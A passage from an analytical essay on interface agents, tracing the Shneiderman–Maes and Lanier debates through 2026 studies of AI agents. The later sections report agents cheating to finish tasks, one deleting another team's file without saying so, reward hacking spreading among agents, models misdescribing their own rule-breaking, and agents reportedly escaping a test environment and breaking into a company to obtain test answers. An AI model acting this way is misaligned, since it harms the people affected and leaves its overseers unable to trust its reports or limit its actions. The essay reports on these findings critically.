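Much of the remaining disagreement arose because Shneiderman and Maes had different cases in mind. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals working with well-organized data, while hers might use the Web for a couple of hours a week. This difference explains why each could show a convincing system, but it doesn't settle what to do when an amateur has to make an important decision.

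An audience member asked about agents in hospitals and cockpits. Maes said she had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong web page, do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Shneiderman cited research on nuclear control rooms and aircraft, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do switch it off, even when it could have helped. He said that in an emergency, people can do only what they have rehearsed.

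They also debated who is responsible for an agent's actions. Shneiderman argued that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer when the fault lies with its programmers or operators. He complained that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents, in which Maes was taking part, had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents but did not see why the problem was specific to agents rather than common to all software.

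Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes predicted that people would question who was responsible when an agent bought something its user did not want. Unlike someone who clicks a "buy" button, the user may not have seen the item or the price. Holding the user responsible seems fair only if they could have known roughly what the agent would do, so responsibility depends on Maes's own condition that users understand their agents.

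In Atlanta, Maes suggested that Shneiderman already used an agent of sorts, his autofocus camera. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the debate with that camera, and most of the pictures came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a small area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and had pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster in the background.

In a note printed with the debate, Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning. The story supports his demand for feedback, and it also shows that a cheap, useful agent can fail without its user noticing until it is too late to repeat the work. But his division of the blame is less simple than the rule he had given the audience, because he included himself though he was neither the programmer nor,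 at that moment, the operator.

### Conversation and the mouse in 2026

Shneiderman said in 1997 that natural-language interaction had not been a success and that the human-like interface was not the future of computing. He was wrong about the future of natural-language interaction. A speaker at CSCW (2026), a conference on collaborative computing, said that hundreds of millions of people use generative AI every day. Many of them use it by conversing with a chatbot.

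Shneiderman made a narrower argument against speech, saying that speaking, unlike pointing, uses the short-term memory people need for solving problems. He therefore expected speech to be useful mainly to disabled people and those whose hands or eyes were busy. Maes largely agreed, and added that speech systems often couldn't understand her accent. Shneiderman's argument was about speaking rather than typing, so the success of typed conversation does not refute it.

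Conversation has not replaced pointing where both are available, either. Parker Ziegler and colleagues gave people a map editor with ordinary mouse controls and a box for typing requests to an AI model. According to Pipeline Mag's *The Prompt Box Lost 94% of the Time to the Ordinary Mouse* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the study, participants made only 6% of their edits through the box. They used it to change many things at once and to do things they assumed the controls could not. Maes had expected untrained users to gain most from delegation, but one near-novice who was struggling with the mouse never tried the box, explaining that they weren't sure how to word a request. The study covered only one kind of visual task, and a map suits the mouse unusually well.

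### Can users predict what an agent will do?

Businesses now use agents for much more than suggesting web pages. MIT News' *What is agentic AI today* (2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which 35% of businesses had deployed AI agents and another 44% planned to. The best current measure of whether agents do as they are told is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat to complete them.

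*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

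By this measure, then, the best agents are quite reliable, while the worst cheat more often than not. But even an agent that cheats only 0.8% of the time is not predictable in Shneiderman's sense. A FilmFinder user knew what moving the slider would do, whereas an agent's user knows at most its average failure rate and still has to find the runs that went wrong.

The average can also change with the agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if they had seen the teammate's work accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. So a rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to behavior in the society of communicating agents that Negroponte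 had in mind.

Explanations are less dependable too. Maes's mail agent could show the stored cases behind a suggestion, but a language model's account of its own conduct is just more generated text. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tests with explicit rules, and according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five broke them. When asked afterwards, the models described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that nobody had prompted them to cheat and the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

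These results also weaken Maes's defence that she chose tasks where errors did little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 complaints from public posts, classifies 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and about 20% as significant or severe. The complaints show that people now give agents access to things whose loss would be serious. The shares don't measure how often agents fail, because the complaints are unverified and people rarely post when nothing goes wrong.

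An agent can now also cause serious harm while doing a low-stakes task. Maes's mail agent could do little worse than delete a message, because its programmers had given it only a few possible actions. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The answers would only have improved their score. The damage such agents can do depends on what they can reach, so a designer who wants Maes's safety margin has to limit their access as well as choose a low-stakes task.

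### What they say now

Shneiderman still objects to the word "agent". In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message sent to a mailing list in March 2026, he calls AI a tool, or a "supertool", and blames the word "agent" for making computers seem human (Shneiderman, 2026). He again proposes a control panel. He writes that most ChatGPT users don't know about its 25 built-in styles, so he would display such choices as buttons and menus. But the user would start with a request in ordinary language, which is a considerable concession because he had dismissed that kind of interface in 1997.

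Chirag Shah, a researcher on information seeking whose reply Shneiderman includes, agrees that AI has no agency but finds "just a tool" too weak. Shah argues that these systems, unlike a hammer, change what people believe they know and obscure who is accountable, because companies deploy them as if they had agency. This improves on Shneiderman's position. Renaming the agent does not help a user who has already let it act unsupervised, although a panel that shows what it is about to do might.

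Maes still favours agents but criticizes the current ones. According to MIT News, she told *Wired* in January 2025 that their builders had optimized them for engineering and "not at all" for "human-design issues". In 2026 she told Sullivan, a writer for MIT, that the field was so focused on more powerful models that it neglected what would happen once people relied on them every day. Both criticisms resemble Shneiderman's 1997 complaint that agent research paid too little attention to the interface.

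The organizers of UIST, a conference on user interfaces, scheduled Shneiderman and Maes to debate again in Detroit on 4 November 2026. UIST's announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), says neither side "won" the first time. Direct manipulation remained the basis of touchscreens and creative tools, and Maes's agents became common under other names, such as recommender systems.

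## Jaron Lanier's "Agents of Alienation" and the replies to it

Jaron Lanier objected to what believing in agents does to people, whereas Shneiderman objected to them mainly as interfaces. Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, founded the virtual reality company VPL and was the best-known pioneer of that field, according to Edge's *Digerati* (1996). He also had some background in artificial intelligence, having worked for Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, at Atari's research laboratory in the early 1980s, according to MIT Media Lab's *MLTalks* (2014).

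In *Agents of Alienation*, Lanier called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil", wrong because it confuses the feedback that leads to good design, and evil because it makes people diminish themselves. He gave the essay as a lecture and posted versions on the Web before adding its final section. Where the essay first appeared in print is less clear. *Artificial Human Nature*, a critical essay on AI, places it in *interactions*, which later printed the Shneiderman–Maes debate, while Open to Debate gives the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as its source. The essay dates from about 1995, since Lanier calls Microsoft Bob, which went on sale that March, "the agent of the moment".

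### Advertisers and bottlenecks

Lanier dealt with his practical objections first because he thought they mattered less. He predicted that if people saw the world through agents, advertisers would learn to control the agents by bribery or hacking. Agents would also become a bottleneck, because small programs have much more in common with each other than people do. An agent's model of its user would be a cartoon that reinforced itself. An agent might classify someone interested in Balinese ritual as interested in travel, and then offer them a travel game show.

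In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter version of "Agents of Alienation" for *Wired*, Lanier predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies". They would learn the inner workings of agents and attract them as flowers attract bees. Anyone without this knowledge would become invisible.

His prediction about advertisers has held up well. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked language models to choose between two products with the same ratings and specifications. They added a sentence to one product's description, then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The table gives the price increase for headphones as a percentage of the original price.

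| Sentence added by the seller | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0 |

For GPT-4o, then, a $130 pair of headphones with the claim about 10,000 customers could be priced at about $147 and still be as attractive as an otherwise identical pair at $130. This need not be a mistake, because popularity and expert advice are evidence of quality if the claims are true. The result in the last row is harder to excuse because both descriptions gave the same fact. The other product's description said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", so the seller gained 22.3% from the wording alone.

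The low figures for Claude Sonnet are partly due to its strong reaction to price, and at equal prices it still favoured the headphones experts recommended. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but they used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and real shops are more complicated. Because the models differ, buyers also can't tell which sentences will influence their own agent.

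Lanier imagined outsiders bribing the agent, but the company that runs the agent can also sell influence over it. Major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026).

The evidence for a bottleneck is more mixed. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose among eight products on a mock shopping site. Purchases in some categories went to a few products, and some brands of stapler never sold. But the models chose differently. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time.

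Agents from different companies are therefore less alike than Lanier expected, although everyone who uses the same model gets the same biases. An update can also change those biases for everyone at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row. Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers, so their results can't show whether agents concentrate purchases more than people do.

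### The five steps

Lanier thought that believers could answer all these objections by imagining better agents. His main argument was that people reduce themselves by acknowledging agents at all, in five steps:

1. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. The person starts to think of the computer as being like a person, much as children do with teddy bears.
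3. The person then starts to think of himself or herself as being like the computer.
4. A computer, unlike a teddy bear, is made of ideas, so the person keeps to the categories and procedures it contains without noticing the loss. Music, for example, becomes whatever MIDI, a standard for encoding notes, can represent.
5. An agent also contains a model of the person, who unconsciously limits their behaviour to what fits the model.

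Only the last step is specific to agents, and Lanier accepted that the others can happen with any software. The third step is the weakest. His only explanation for it is "unavoidable psychological algebra", but if this were unavoidable, a child who treats a teddy bear as a person would come to think of herself as a bear. Lanier distinguishes bears from computers only in the fourth step, so that distinction cannot explain the third.

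Lanier's evidence was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, which had agent features for turning handwritten notes into tasks. He told readers to watch how its users contorted themselves to take simple notes, or emphasized tasks that happened to fit a database, such as "Call Mom!" The behaviour he described is plausible, but it does not show that belief in an agent caused it. A year or so later, PalmPilot owners learned a simplified alphabet so that the device could read their writing, even though nobody had told them it was intelligent.

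Lanier gives a better example in the *Wired* version. He wrote that many people already lead lives designed to look good to the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. They fit themselves to a software model because it affects whether they get a loan, and they don't have to think of the database as a person, or as smart. The example makes the fifth step more believable and the first three less necessary.

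### An agent that its user can edit

Lanier claimed that an agent differs from a filter only in the psychology of its user. In his view, if two very similar programs have identical capabilities, one is an agent if its user has given up responsibility for understanding and editing what it does. He mocked the agent as a program that hides a "haphazard personality profile" of its user from that user. He wrote that letting people edit the profile would "of course" satisfy him, but that a program whose insides are exposed is no longer an agent, because it has no room left for autonomy.

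By this definition, Kasbah hardly contained agents, since its users typed in the prices and deadlines that governed each sale. Maes's mail agent was a borderline case, because it showed the earlier messages on which it based each suggestion and let users set the thresholds. In the 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes, Shneiderman praised Maes's advice to designers, on one of her slides, to "make the user model available to the user", but he said most work on agents did not do this. Lanier's argument is therefore a serious objection to agents with hidden user models, but much of his quarrel with Maes was over what to call programs whose user models are visible.

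The objection is stronger against agents built on language models. A user can edit the instructions and notes that such an agent keeps, but not the billions of learned numbers that produce its choices. Someone who shopped with GPT-4o could read their whole profile and find no sign that claims like "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" influence the model's choices.

Agents and filters also differ in what they can do, not only in how users think of them. A program that buys a CD while its user is asleep can spend money, unlike one that only lists CDs. A profile editor would help users correct the agent's record of their taste, but they would still need to know what it had bought.

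Lanier complained that believers in agents always promised better ones later and asked everyone to put up with bad ones in the meantime. His own position is just as hard to refute, because he attacked all agents "on the basis that they do not exist". However good an agent seems, he can say that its users have made themselves stupid enough to be impressed.

But part of his argument is testable. Researchers could give two groups the same filter, call it an intelligent agent for one group and a search tool for the other, and compare how often people corrected it and how varied their requests were. If the label made no difference, that would be evidence against his claim about psychology. Lanier described no such comparison. He did mention that hundreds of people had told him after talks that he had completely changed how they thought about computers, which shows that the argument persuades people.

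### The Turing test and the three principles

Lanier knew that his objections would fail if agents really were autonomous, and perhaps even conscious. He therefore turned to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the version he discussed, if the judge can't tell, there is no scientific basis for giving people a different status from machines. Lanier objected that the judge is the most flexible part of the experiment, so the test can't show whether a machine passed because it had become smarter or because people had become stupider.

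This is a good criticism of a test that depends on people's impressions, but it does not apply to tasks with checkable results. A chess program, for example, does not win by lowering a judge's standards. Lanier would reply that winning at chess is not evidence of experience, which he thought no experiment could measure. His account of Turing is unreliable. He wrote that Turing devised the test as an escape from the flesh while undergoing forced hormone treatment for homosexuality, but Turing published it in 1950, two years before his conviction.

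The essay proposes three principles to prevent similar confusions:

- Treat computers as nothing more than fancy conduits that bring people together.
- Never treat information as real on its own, because it has meaning only when people use it.
- Never believe that software models can represent people.

The third principle is too strong if it covers models with a narrow purpose. A calendar represents when someone is free well enough to arrange a meeting. The first principle is surprisingly close to Maes's own account of her work. In a talk published as Edge's *Intelligence Augmentation* (1998), she explained that her restaurant recommender contained no knowledge about restaurants and relied on other diners' opinions, which makes collaborative filtering something like a conduit between people.

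### Negroponte and Maes reply

Negroponte's reply survives only in Lanier's account. He reportedly thought it "irresponsible" of Lanier to present the argument in public "because it could mislead people". This objection did not address the argument itself. Lanier's response was no better. He suggested that many of his opponents hoped to live forever by backing themselves up onto a computer tape, which had no bearing on whether they were right about mail filters.

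Maes debated Lanier on the website HotWired, and she later named him, in 1997, when she answered the criticism that agents make their users dumb. "To some extent it's true," she said. She gave the example of a car mechanic, which she also used to defend giving up some control. If she never repaired her car, she would never learn about cars, but she wanted to spend the time learning other things, and she could always call somebody who did know.

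Her answer deals with lost skill, which was not quite Lanier's point. Unlike a mechanic repairing a car, an agent that chooses someone's news and music needs a model of their personality and may influence what they want next.

Maes came closer to addressing this problem in the 1998 talk. Adapting a remark by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, she said that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation. Her example was the pocket calculator, which had made people forget the tricks they once used to do complicated sums in their heads. She was happy to stop checking the fridge for milk, but more careful about news, where an agent that keeps supplying favourite subjects can produce "tunnel vision".

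Her group had therefore built two versions of a personalized newspaper. One showed readers only the articles the agent selected, and the other showed the whole paper with those articles highlighted. The second version meets much of Lanier's objection to the cartoon model, because readers can see what the agent passed over. It also loses much of the time saving Negroponte wanted, because someone with no time to browse on a Monday morning still gets the whole newspaper.

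John Brockman, who interviewed Maes, raised a different difficulty, that the agents would belong to companies with something to sell and users would lose control of their data. According to Edge, Maes replied that Firefly and Netscape had proposed a standard under which users would own their profiles and websites would have to ask for each piece of information. The standard would protect the profile from sellers, but it would not stop them from writing product descriptions that appeal to the agent.

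### Essays written with ChatGPT

Maes later helped to investigate the loss of skill that she had accepted in 1997. She is the last-named author of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which divided 54 people into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, so that ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

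The group without tools had the strongest connectivity, a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is related. The search group came next and the ChatGPT group last. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that when they later wrote without ChatGPT, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of those who had worked unaided from the start.

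Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They could not reconstruct how Kosmyna's team had corrected for up to 1,000 statistical comparisons of brain activity. They also found that the results and discussion sections of Kosmyna's paper contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The search group, which also had outside help, could quote its essays as well as the group without tools. This counts against the idea that any delegation creates "cognitive debt", that paper's term for the long-term harm of relying on a tool for one's thinking.

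Kosmyna told *Nature* that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain", and that more connectivity is not necessarily better. The most secure finding, that people remember less of an essay they did not fully write, is unsurprising. The study supports Maes's concession about cars more than Lanier's five steps, because it measured memory and brain activity rather than whether people had come to see themselves as like a computer.

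Research on trust is closer to his first step. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) links students' trust in generative AI to weaker habits of thinking. It suggests a cycle in which delegation weakens a skill, making further delegation necessary. The study surveyed 299 students, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). A survey can't establish that the cycle exists, since students who already dislike effortful thinking have more reason to trust the tool. But more experienced users were not reliably more careful, which counts against the idea that people grow out of deference.

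### Lanier's later views

Lanier still rejects the idea of AI as a being, but he now says more about the people whose work it depends on. In a later conversation on Edge, he compared AI to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god but in practice serve an elite. He argued that automatic translation needs examples from human translators, while whoever runs the computers makes the money.

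He developed this in "There Is No A.I.", an essay in *The New Yorker* in April 2023. He argued that AI is a tool, not a creature, and that a large language model is best seen as a new way of combining what many people have made. He proposed "data dignity", under which people would be credited, and sometimes paid, when their work had shaped a result. This turns his 1995 principle about conduits into a policy. It also removes a weakness of the old argument, because he can attribute good results to the people who supplied the data instead of explaining them away as a sign that users have become stupid. However, it is difficult to trace a particular answer back to those people, and none of them decided which headphones an agent should buy.

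In March 2025 he returned to the effect on users in "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", also in *The New Yorker*, about people who fall in love with chatbots. In 1995 he thought users had to contort themselves to see a person in the Newton. Seeing a person in a fluent chatbot takes much less effort, so his second step is now easier to believe.
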